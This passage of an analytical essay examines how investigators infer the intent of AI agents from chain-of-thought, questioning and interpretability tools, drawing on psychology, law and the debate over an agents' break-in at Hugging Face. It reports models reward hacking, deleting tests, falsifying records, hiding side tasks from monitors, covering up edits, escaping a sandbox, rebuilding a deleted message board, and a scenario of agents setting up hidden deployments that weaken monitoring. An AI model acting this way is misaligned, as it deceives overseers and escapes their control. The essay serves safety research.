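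An experiment modelled on the Hugging Face attack could combine these changes. Some agents would get an impossible task and others an easy one. In half the runs of each kind, the agents would also be able to reach an unguarded credential that didn't help with the task. Agents that only wanted to pass might try the credential when stuck, in case it helped, but should leave it alone when the task was easy. If they took it in both cases and kept it after passing, task-level intent would no longer be enough to explain their behaviour.

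A positive result in such a test would tell us more than a negative one. If a goal affected behaviour in one run out of a thousand, an experiment with 1,000 runs would miss it about 37% of the time. A capable model might also recognise the experiment, and a scheming model would then behave just like one that wasn't scheming. After building more than 20 environments, Gerson and Aditya think current models are generally not misaligned enough to consistently show the behaviours they look for unless the setup is somewhat contrived. They name reward hacking and deception in realistic coding tasks as the exceptions, and plan to study those next.

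## What agents' reasoning, answers and internal states reveal

Investigators can infer an agent's reasons from how its behaviour changes in experiments. They can also look for the reasons more directly, by reading what the agent wrote while it worked, questioning it afterwards, or measuring states inside the model. In the log file example, they would look for evidence of whether the agent deleted the file to free disk space or to hide what it did.

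| Source | It knew the log recorded its actions | It deleted the log to hide them | It was serving a goal beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | It writes this before deleting the log | It gives hiding as its reason and rejects plans that would leave a copy | It names an aim that outlasts the task and reasons towards the same aim in unrelated tasks |
| Later answers | It reports something it could only have learned from the log before deleting it | It gives the same reason however investigators word the question, and its actions fit | It names an aim that correctly predicts what it does in other tasks |
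| Internal states | A state representing this fact is active before the deletion | Suppressing the state for concealment prevents the deletion | The same state steers its behaviour in unrelated tasks |

Most published evidence is about what agents knew. Less is about their aims, and very little could reveal a goal beyond the task.

### How often models write down what moved them

A model can work things out without writing about them, so its chain of thought may leave out what drove its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured how often this happens by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

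Researchers trained a model on questions where a clue pointed to a wrong answer that the scorer would reward. The model learned to exploit the clue almost every time, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer to the user, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Anyone reading only the answers would have missed about two-thirds of the cases. The models acknowledged the hint in nearly 88% of their chains of thought. That is far above Anthropic's figures, but Anthropic tested different models, and a model can acknowledge a hint without admitting that it settled the answer.

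A break-in that lasts for hours takes planning, unlike choosing a hinted answer, and a model may find it hard to plan one without writing anything down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which Anthropic told models to complete a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one without alerting a monitor that could read their reasoning. Mythos Preview succeeded in roughly 4% to 5% of attempts, the highest rate of any model Anthropic had tested, mainly because it kept the side task out of its reasoning. That model could therefore hide a long plan, but still found it difficult.

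### Why an admission counts for more than silence

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent knew it was breaking a rule. Suppose also, using invented rates, that agents that know this write it down in 40% of runs, and that agents that don't know write something similar in 1%. If investigators find an admission, the probability that the agent knew rises to about 98%. If they find none, it falls only to about 38%, because most agents that knew would also have written nothing. If agents that knew wrote it down in only 2% of runs, finding no admission would leave the probability almost unchanged.

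An agent's admission is evidence only of what the agent admits. An agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote that its user had authorised only the target server. This was good evidence that the agent knew the limit, but not of why the agent exceeded it. An agent's text reveals its aim only if it connects the act to a result the agent wanted.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, asked to write a fast program, wrote one that found the answer the scorer had already calculated and returned it. Its code comments openly explained the shortcut. To find out whether o3 reasoned about cheating beforehand, METR built a classifier, which OpenAI ran on the chains of thought from 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI then shared the 15 highest-scoring chains of thought and 10 chosen at random. In each one METR examined, the reasoning closely matched what the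 model described in its output.

This is good evidence of task-level intent in the runs where o3 wrote about cheating. It can't show how often o3 cheated without writing about it, because the classifier looked for suspicious reasoning and would have given those runs low scores.

METR could follow o3's reasoning, but describes it as terse and often not in complete English sentences. It is easy to read too much into such text. For example, an agent might write "grader reads final file only. skip server check?" It may have noticed a fact about the scorer, wondered whether the scorer skips a check, or considered skipping one itself. Even in the last case, it hasn't decided anything yet. Someone who knows that the agent went on to cheat will probably see a plan in those words, and so use the outcome as evidence of the intention. One safeguard is to have people who don't know the outcome read the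 passage in context.

In some of METR's other cases, the agents' reasoning wasn't clear enough to establish their intent. On one set of programming problems, agents often wrongly assumed that their files contained the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledges that it may not really be cheating. On another task, models used functions that the instructions prohibited, and METR couldn't tell whether the models were trying to raise their scores or had forgotten the rule.

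### A model that writes less about its misbehaviour

The absence of incriminating reasoning has become weaker evidence about intent in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. Gizmodo quotes Astra's system card as calling this a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its reasoning.

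*Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes a passage from the system card saying that OpenAI measured how much the chain of thought reveals about misbehaviour when it occurs, so better behaviour alone can't explain the decrease. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these were mostly tests in which it asked for evasion. It found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in innocent-looking text.

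In the example with invented rates, suppose agents that know they are breaking a rule write this down in 20% of runs instead of 40%. An admission still raises the probability that the agent knew to about 95%, but silence lowers it only to 45%. Investigators can still trust admissions about as much as before, but they will find fewer.

When a model writes less in its chain of thought, it is also harder to tell whether the model has improved. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor that raised the flags relied partly on the models' reasoning, some of that drop could come from Astra writing less about what it was doing. Running the monitor on the models' actions alone would help to check this.

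Developers could make the problem worse by penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. METR warns that the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and in the worst case to leave all its misaligned reasoning out of its chain of thought. A model's design can also make its reasoning harder to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their internal results through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work without writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

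### What agents say when questioned

After o3 planned to return the scorer's own answer, METR asked it whether the plan matched the user's intention. It said no 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks where it had cheated, it reliably said that its actions were what the user wanted.

The ten answers are evidence against the explanation that o3 couldn't tell what the user wanted. METR contrasts o3 with an earlier AI system that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and had no general knowledge of what people meant the game to be. o3 had the relevant knowledge, but its answers don't show that it was using that knowledge when it made the plan, because METR's question directed its attention to the user's intention and the task may not have.

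*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) has a similar difficulty. Its researchers asked models, in a separate chat, to look for illogical steps in their own earlier reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found one in all 13 cases where people had confirmed an error, and the researchers suggest that the strongest models are aware of making such errors. But Claude also raised false alarms on 40 of the other 56 questions. A model asked to look for faults may report them whether or not they exist, and finding an error later doesn't show that the model noticed it at the time.

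The first objection applies less to METR's result, because o3 sometimes defended what it had done. A better control would be to ask o3 the same question about honest solutions. If it said those also went against the user's intention, its ten answers would mean little.

Researchers can test whether inattention explains the cheating by reminding the model of the rule before it acts. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several added instructions, which told o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. The instructions had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It also planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences. It is therefore unlikely that o3 cheated on that task because it forgot what the user wanted. METR suggests that o3 might have seen its tasks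 as a game in which finding an unconventional solution was part of the challenge.

Claude Mythos 5 responded differently to reminders in Anthropic's reruns. It usually stopped if it had just read a reminder about the task's scope. That looks more like the model had the relevant knowledge but had stopped using it.

Answers are less reliable evidence of aims, because the wording of a question can suggest the reply. Anthropic told the internal research model from its cybersecurity incidents that it had explained away evidence that the internet was real, then asked whether this was biased. Every answer conceded at least some bias, and 60% conceded it fully. Either honesty or a tendency to agree with the questioner could produce these answers. Anthropic also asked whether the model would continue if it were certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those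 it still continued the task, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do.

An agent's answers can also depend on which record of its work it can see. In long runs, software replaces part of the transcript with a summary to save space. Just before one such summary, Mythos 5 almost never acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. Just afterwards, it did so in about 40% of answers, although its earlier actions were the same. When a model explains an earlier act, it may be inferring a plausible reason from the record, much as an outside reader would.

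Asking an agent whether it has a goal beyond the task reveals little. An agent without such a goal would say no, but a scheming agent would also have reason to say no, and an agent that says yes could be role-playing. The answer is useful only if it leads to a prediction that investigators can check in another task.

### Concealment inside the model

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic uses a sparse autoencoder to split these into features, and names each feature after the kinds of text that activate it. It also trained a version of the model, called an activation verbaliser, to describe activations in ordinary language. These descriptions can include made-up details, so Anthropic gives more weight to ideas that recur across many words.

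Anthropic applied these tools to early versions of Mythos Preview that had broken rules or got around restrictions.

| What the model did | What it wrote | What the tools indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the answer to its task by accident, used it and widened its confidence interval | That the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight" | Avoiding suspicion |
| Edited files without permission, by a method that then erased itself | That the erasure would keep later file comparisons clean | Cleaning up to avoid detection |
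| Used macros against instructions, then labelled its work as free of them | Nothing about grading | Misleading an automated checker |
| Deleted a test file after being told not to modify tests | That removing a file is different from modifying one | Worry about how a grader would treat the deletion |

The widened interval is the clearest case of concealment, mostly because the model wrote down its reason. The tools showed no worrying features active when the model wrote the search that exposed the answer, which suggests that the exposure was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model therefore seems to have recognised that it had privileged information before it decided what to submit.

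Anthropic's reading of the next step is more questionable. When the model wrote that its actions were unintentional, features for rationalising theft were active, and Anthropic suggests that the model regarded this as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But Anthropic had also concluded that the model had seen the answer by accident, so the excuse was at least partly true, though it didn't excuse the model for using the answer and hiding that it had done so.

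In the other three cases, the tools indicated something the model had not written. The self-erasing edit is the most interesting for judging intent, because the model gave a technically plausible reason that an investigator with only the transcript might have accepted. Anthropic found cover-ups in less than 0.001% of interactions with the early versions and no clear case in the final version.

### From detecting a concept to finding a cause

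A feature can be active without causing the behaviour. In one training task, a bug left Mythos Preview without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, which was a valid solution. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it did so. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model saw itself as ignoring an implied restriction, but someone who saw only the feature's name might have expected a much worse act.

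In another case, a safety system stopped the model from writing a risky permission into a script. The model agreed with the decision, then rewrote the script so that the user could add the permission later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, though the text mentioned neither. The verbaliser described the model as thinking that the task legitimately needed the permission and that leaving it to the user was right. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked that the model was getting around a check, not a belief that this was wrong. The features alone would suggest that the model was silently plotting.

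The two tools also gave different results for the deleted test. The verbaliser's output mentioned a grader at about 10% of the words in the transcript, but no autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader was active. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbaliser, and suspects that its autoencoder was too small to learn that feature. This may be right, but the task instructions had mentioned rewards, so a model could represent grading just because it had read about it.

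Anthropic tests whether an internal state causes an act by adding a feature's pattern to the model's activations, or subtracting it, and rerunning the model. In one case, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active while Mythos Preview searched for login credentials that nobody had given it. When Anthropic suppressed the feature, the model did the task by ordinary means and never seemed to consider the search. When Anthropic strengthened the feature, the model also searched less, because it more often called the task unsafe and refused.

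Nobody could have learned this by watching the feature. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both a risky act and the judgment that the act is bad. Weak activation can make the act more likely by bringing it to mind, while strong activation can stop the model from going ahead. A strong signal of wrongdoing inside a model may therefore restrain the behaviour rather than motivate it.

Anthropic also looked for causes of a model's destructive acts, such as deleting files without permission. Strengthening internal states associated with being peaceful or relaxed made these acts more common, while strengthening frustration, paranoia or a perfectionist character made them less common. The calmer states made the model deliberate less before acting, and deliberation generally made it more careful. These results fit recklessness better than a wish to do damage.

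Anthropic hasn't tested whether the unwritten thoughts about graders caused the false label or the deleted test. It could suppress the internal state associated with misleading a checker and count how often the model still adds the label. If the label disappears but the model keeps using macros, the label was probably meant to deceive the checker. A behavioural test of the self-erasing edit could check whether the model still makes the method erase itself when it knows that nobody can trace its changes. If it does, it would be more believable that the model wanted to keep file comparisons clean. Both tests would concern aims within a task.

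One of Anthropic's interventions does provide evidence about goals beyond the task. In its automated behaviour tests, an early version of Mythos Preview sometimes seemed to think it was being tested but didn't write this. A scheming model might behave well only because it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic suppressed the internal states that represent being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly because the model helped more with harmful requests, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

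If the model had behaved well to hide a goal of its own, those behaviours should have increased most. The result is some evidence against such a goal, but not strong evidence. Anthropic could suppress the states only gently, because stronger interventions made the model's output degenerate. A model with such a goal might therefore still have been suspicious enough to behave well.

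## How people judge intent in machines

Someone still has to read the transcripts, answers and internal measurements and decide whether they amount to intent. Experiments by psychologists and philosophers show that this decision depends on more than what was in the agent's mind.

### The chairman who didn't care

In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as he can get. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The second version replaces "harm" with "help".

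Most people who read about harm (82%) said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally. A second experiment, with 42 people, described a lieutenant who wants to take a hill and doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. When his order moved them into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out of the line of fire, 30% said he had done that intentionally.

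Each man has the same aim and the same indifference in both versions. By Ward and colleagues' test, the change to the environment is a side effect in both, because the chairman would still have wanted the programme even if that change had been certain to happen without it. Knobe thought blame might explain the difference. On a scale from 0 to 6, people gave the two men an average of 4.8 for blame when the effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good.

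Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, a page in an atlas of replications, lists the effect there as 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original, and lists a second successful replication. But Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, gave 16 stories to 416 Iranian students and did not find the effect. Each story had 26 readers, enough that a gap as wide as Knobe's would probably have shown up, so the effect may depend on the story or the readers.

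Judgments of knowledge show a similar effect. Beebe and Buckwalter (2010) found that people are more willing to say the chairman knew he would harm the environment than that he knew he would help it.

Philosophers disagree about what the asymmetry means. Moral judgment may be part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman accept that people use "intentionally" this way, as Knobe notes in a reply to them, but they question what this shows about the concept. They suggest that people call the harm intentional because denying it would sound like excusing the chairman. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes work by Uttich and Lombrozo, who think people respond to a broken norm, moral or not.

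The last explanation makes people's judgments look more reasonable. Someone who cared about the environment would have had a reason to stop the harmful programme but not the helpful one, so going ahead reveals indifference only in the harmful case. However, readers already know from the chairman's answer that he is indifferent in both cases. Even if his decision did reveal indifference, it would not show that he wanted the harm.

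### An AI in the chairman's place

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 people in the United States a story about Jarvis, who used a fertiliser that polluted groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. The season was either dry, and many people fell ill, or rainy, and nobody did.

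People rated the robot's knowledge of the pollution, and its desire for it, about as high as the human's and the company's. Whether anyone fell ill had no significant overall effect on either rating. This limits how far Knobe's result extends. Knobe changed what the chairman expected to happen, but only the weather differed between Jarvis's good and bad outcomes. People may therefore see more intent when an agent expects harm, but not when harm results from bad luck.

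On average, people rated Jarvis as wanting the pollution more when Jarvis knew about it, although the average rating stayed below the midpoint of the scale. Anyone reading about an AI incident may also infer that an agent wanted an outcome because it knew about it, but that knowledge is only weak evidence of what the agent wanted.

A bad outcome can also make people more lenient towards a machine. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the human or the company. If the robot knew about the pollution, they blamed it less when the pollution made people ill than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people faced with real harm look for a human to hold responsible.

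The machine's appearance may matter too. Kegel and Ghanem (2024), in *You Did That on Purpose!*, found Knobe's asymmetry for a human and for a very humanlike android, but not for a less humanlike robot. An AI agent has no face, but it writes about its plans in the first person, so it isn't clear whether readers would judge it more like the android or the robot. *The Group Knobe Effect* reports the asymmetry in judgments about groups, which may affect how people read reports of a "swarm" of agents.

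Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story much closer to recent incidents. A user asks an AI to make money, and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. In the first study, 50 people rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the AI 78 for blame and the user 45. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the losses, 68 to 38. A second study, with about 160 people, varied who had decided what.

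| Who decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Foresight of the user | Foresight of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 | 81 | 52 |
| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose the hacking | 50 | 74 | 42 | 69 |
| The AI chose both, in order to gain power | 49 | 73 | 41 | 69 |

In the second row, the AI hacks the accounts to do its task, and in the third it has a goal beyond the task, but the ratings are almost the same. Public anger about an incident is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent had a goal beyond its task. Carro and Lagnado didn't ask about intent directly, and the harm was the same in every version, so their results can't show whether people see more intent behind worse harm.

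The ratings also depended on who else was in the story. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, blame for the user in the second situation fell from 50 to 28, even though the user's actions were the same. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's.

AI models that grade incidents may have similar biases. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) gave 80 stories like Knobe's to three small open models. The versions that had only learned to predict text rated harmful and helpful side effects as about equally intentional, but after further training, all three models rated the harmful ones as more intentional. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to score its catalogue, and Wijk and colleagues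 used GPT-5.6 Sol to tag motives. Those models are far larger, so they may not share the bias. Researchers could check by giving the grader two copies of a transcript that differ only in how much harm resulted and seeing whether its judgment of the motive changes.

### When severity is evidence

Claude Haiku 4.5's false homicide tip ended up as spam. If a detective had believed it and arrested someone, the incident would have been far worse, and many people would probably have found it more sinister. But the model would have written the same words for the same reasons, so the arrest would not be evidence about its intent.

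When an agent expects a harm to be severe and acts anyway, the severity is evidence of how little weight it gives the harm. In the workaround example, the forbidden route raised the chance of passing by 0.80, and an agent took it if the harm multiplied by the weight the agent gave it was less than 0.80. With harm of size 1, the half-caring agent (w = 0.5) takes the route. With harm of size 10, the weighted harm is 5, so that agent refuses. An agent that expects harm of size 10 and still takes the route must give the harm a weight below 0.08.

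If an agent goes ahead despite expecting greater harm, that can show it doesn't care about avoiding the harm, but not whether it wants the harm, because an indifferent agent and a harm-seeking one would both go ahead. Incident reports should therefore record how much harm the agent expected separately from how much it caused.

### The argument after the Hugging Face attack

When OpenAI announced in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the public knew how serious the attack was but knew very little about the agents' reasoning. Many commentators took positions before outside investigators published their findings in late August.

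Security researchers Schneier and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* that the attack was not malicious. They compare AI agents to genies that grant wishes literally, and call the gap between what we say and what we mean the "Genie coefficient". For example, an agent asked to save money on a phone plan might cancel the plan. They point out that filtering out bad instructions can't prevent this, because the instructions were fine. In August, Schneier (2026) also described the UK AI Security Institute's cases as "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

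The investigators found no wish to harm Hugging Face, which supports the first half of this view. The second half has less support. The instructions had said that only the specified flaw counted, and agents wrote that they lacked permission, so the problem wasn't mainly a gap between words and meaning. The genie comparison covers both misunderstanding a wish and understanding it but not caring, but clearer instructions are a much better remedy for misunderstanding.

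Other critics objected to any talk of the agents' intent. One told Platformer, "The only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action." Another attributed the attack to training on hacker stories and science fiction. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made the argument more carefully when discussing the UK institute's tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American, adding that calling this "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind it. This is the critics' best point, because a company could use its model's supposed intentions as an excuse.

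Platformer argues that AI companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them, and that the victim of a break-in has little reason to care whether the attacker is sentient.

The agents' own plans are more direct evidence about intent. They formed a theory about the scorer from a research paper, then attacked Hugging Face to learn more. The prompt alone doesn't explain that choice. Scientific American reports that in the UK tests, some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have finished the task as intended. When someone challenged the agent that was promoting malicious code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Attributing all this to training doesn't rule out intent, because human intentions have causes too, and Ward and colleagues' definition applies whatever the causes were.

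In *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that in some sense the AI did only what it was told, but argues that misaligned AI was always going to look like this. In the field's best-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the world into paperclips. Alexander expects training on tasks to produce several kinds of goals, including succeeding at the current task and becoming more capable in general. The attack is much better evidence for the first than for the second, which would be a goal beyond the task.

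In a later post, *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander acknowledges that the AI went against the benchmark's instructions and quotes a warning from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Shlegeris suspects that OpenAI gave some of the models no alignment training, in which case the attack can't show that such training fails. Alexander takes the warning seriously but notes that Shlegeris is guessing.

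Alexander also reports the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves and a rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Alexander places the attack in the first category. The distinction is useful because it separates cheating on a test from trying to escape human control, but it differs from the one between task-level intent and a goal beyond the task. According to Scientific American, OpenAI deleted the agents' message board and rebuilt the system that held it, and agents then re-created the board by another method. They could have evaded OpenAI's control this way just to pass their tasks.

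Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies AI scheming, is concerned that agents keep choosing methods nobody authorised. He told Scientific American that the behaviour appears across several developers, which have enormous financial reasons to remove it but still can't. Meta has since disclosed that one of its models, given internet access by mistake, exploited a flaw at another company. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that people have lumped together incidents with different causes, since some agents broke out of containment and others had internet access from the start. But his objection is about how the agents got access, and doesn't address Hobbhahn's concern about what they did with it.

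A better reply to Hobbhahn is that developers also have an opposing incentive, because persistence makes models more useful. Anthropic, for example, worried that tasks that taught Mythos 5 limits had made it lazy. Newer Claude models have also done better than Mythos 5 in simulation, so more effort may reduce the behaviour. Hobbhahn says the science is too immature to show whether the behaviour is inevitable.

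The most alarming assessment came from Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity. She felt that the attack was more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Those earlier hacks typically involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file, rather than a large group working together. She thinks another jump of that size could motivate agents to set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside an AI company, and that they will probably be able to do so within six months. Such a deployment could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until it controlled the development of later systems.

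"Halfway" is hard to assess because there is no scale for the distance. The agents were also trying to fool a scorer, so they had no lasting use for a hidden deployment. Cotra acknowledges that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky. But her scenario may not require any single agent to have a lasting goal. Tools and access can outlast the agents that created them, as they did in the 19 July intrusion, and later agents may maintain them because they help with the next task.

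Limited damage can mislead people as easily as severe damage. Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for being reassured by the attack's mild consequences, and compares this to judging a cancer by its first cough.

These disagreements are of different kinds, so evidence that settles one may have no bearing on another.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
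| Did the agents know they lacked permission? | Fact | The transcripts, which show that at least some did |
| Would they have attacked if they had been sure of a pass? | Fact | An experiment with the same or a similar model |
| Had the models received alignment training? | Fact | Disclosure by OpenAI |
| Can a system have intent that isn't in its prompt? | Meaning | Agreement on a definition |
| Was this "rogue" AI? | Meaning | Agreement on whether the word refers to behaviour or aims |
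| Can developers train the behaviour out? | Forecast | Results from successive models on tests they believe are real |
| Will agents soon set up a lasting hidden deployment? | Forecast | Events, if monitoring is good enough to detect one |

Schneier and Cotra could both be right, though they seem to disagree, because an attack can be free of malice and still be a step towards agents that nobody can control. Even if the critics are right about the word "intent", Cotra's forecast is no less likely, because it is about what agents will do.

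## Telling a harmless demonstration from preparation for serious harm

A small step by an AI agent can do no damage and still make a serious act possible later. Investigators who find such a step have to work out whether the agent was only showing that something worked or was getting ready to use it. A step counts as preparation if its main use is to make a later harmful act possible, easier to carry out, or harder to detect.

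### Three things called demonstrations

Researchers build some demonstrations to draw bad behaviour out of a model. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Anthropic had several Claude agents share a workspace and compete for resources and marks, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. A staged scenario like this shows what a model can do, but not how readily it would do the same elsewhere.

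An agent may also offer proof that it has succeeded. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model reached the internet and sent the researcher an unexpected email. It also posted details of its escape on several hard-to-find public websites, which Anthropic calls a "concerning and unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success".

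The escape reveals little about intent, because the user had asked for it. The model itself was also running on a different computer, so it hadn't escaped from Anthropic. The publication, however, needs explaining. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the publication as a separate incident and names Anthropic among the parties it allegedly harmed.

Finally, an agent may run a small trial to find out whether a technique works, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did when they falsified a few entries in their own transcripts. A trial is usually preparation, since there is little point in testing a technique that nobody will use, but an agent looking for security flaws might run one to confirm a flaw and report it. Whether a trial was preparation for harm therefore depends mainly on what the technique was for.

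One act can fit more than one of these descriptions. Mythos Preview's posts showed that it had succeeded, but an account of an escape can also help anyone who wants to repeat it. Calling an act a demonstration therefore doesn't establish that it was harmless.

### The law of attempt

Criminal law has to draw a similar line. Someone who buys a crowbar has not attempted a burglary until they do something like force a window with it. Courts traditionally asked how close the person had come to completing the crime. In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), four men drove around New York looking for a payroll clerk they planned to rob. Police arrested the men before they found him, and the state's highest court held that they had not come close enough for attempted robbery.

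The Model Penal Code's test depends instead on what the person has already done. It requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime, and the step must strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. Its examples include searching for the intended victim, scouting the place, and having tools specially designed for unlawful use. Rizzo and his companions could well have been guilty under this test.

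Under another of the Code's rules, courts judge an attempt by the facts as the person believed them to be, so someone who shoots a dummy, thinking it is a sleeping enemy, has attempted murder. By the same reasoning, an attack inside a simulation is good evidence of a harmful aim if the agent believed its victims were real. An attack on a real company is much weaker evidence if the agent believed the company was simulated.

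The analogy with agents fails in several places. A step corroborates a bad purpose only if few people would take it for an innocent reason. Few people carry lock picks outside a bank at midnight for an innocent reason. But an agent that is stuck may search for credentials and explore a network because training rewarded it for trying everything, so these steps are much weaker evidence of a bad purpose than if a person took them.

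The law of attempt also usually deals with someone who intends to complete the crime. But after an agent's run ends, a later agent may use what the first one left behind, as happened in OpenAI's systems on 19 July. Conspiracy law covers people who agree to commit a crime, but agents can build on each other's work without agreeing on anything.

Criminal attempt generally requires purpose, so someone who is merely reckless and causes no harm has usually not attempted a crime. Many of the agents in recent incidents look reckless, so a developer who waited for proof of purpose would miss recklessness, which is already the most familiar danger.

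Because the law punishes people, it waits until they have gone beyond mere preparation, so that they have room to change their minds. A developer who pauses an agent loses only some work and computing time, so it can intervene during preparation. Unlike a court, it can also rerun the agent from just before the step in question to see what it does next.

### Six questions about a step

**Does the step have a use beyond the score?** A working credential has many uses after a test is over, whereas an answer copied from the test has none. If a step does nothing for the score, the agent must have taken it for some other reason, or for none. But things with wider uses usually help the agent pass too, as shared credentials did in the Hugging Face attack. A step that helps only with the score could still serve a hidden goal, because high scores would help a scheming model get deployed.

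**Does the effect outlast the task?** An agent that only wants to pass has no reason to care what happens afterwards. But a lasting effect alone is weak evidence, because ordinary work is meant to last and agents also leave things behind when they haven't learned to tidy up. It is stronger evidence if the agent worked to make the effect last, for example by hiding a second copy of a file in case someone deleted the first. Even then, the agent may be serving a task, either its own or another agent's, as when some Hugging Face agents left alerts for their peers.

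**Is the agent hiding the step from the scorer or from people?** Hiding it from the scorer suggests the agent wants a pass it hasn't earned, while hiding it from people may mean it expects them to stop it. When a scorer and a staff member read the same record, a false entry misleads both, so these motives are hard to tell apart. A better clue is what the agent expects its reader to do, such as grade it or shut it down. Hiding nothing doesn't prove innocence, since an agent may not realise anyone would object.

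**Does the agent stop when told to, or when an allowed route appears?** If it does, it probably didn't value the forbidden step for its own sake. However, the effect of a reminder can fade within a few turns, as it did with Mythos 5, and a scheming agent would stop whenever it thought people were watching. The Model Penal Code's rule is helpful here because it excuses people who abandon a crime voluntarily and completely, but not those who stop because the risk of being caught has risen or because they are waiting for a better moment. Investigators can check for this by letting the agent continue long after the reminder, with no sign of supervision.

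Whether a step can be undone matters most for deciding how urgently to respond. Anthropic asked outside users of Mythos Preview not to deploy it where its reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. Reversibility is weak evidence of intent, however. GPT-5 permanently deleted a virtual machine by mistake, while careful preparation for harm is often easy to reverse because the harmful act hasn't happened yet. A step also can't be undone until someone finds it, and a company that could revoke stolen access within minutes may not discover the theft for months. How the agent handled the risk is better evidence of its intent. For example, making a backup before a dangerous change is a sign of some care.

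Whether the behaviour recurs in unrelated tasks is the most direct test for a goal beyond the task, but trained habits recur too, and incidents that look separate can have a common source. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one partner built all the evaluations in which Claude models broke into real systems. Those four incidents are therefore closer to one setting repeated than to four unrelated tasks.

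The table applies the questions to Mythos Preview's publication, the Hugging Face agents' small tests of falsifying records, and the government form that an unreleased Claude model submitted after losing the practice copy.

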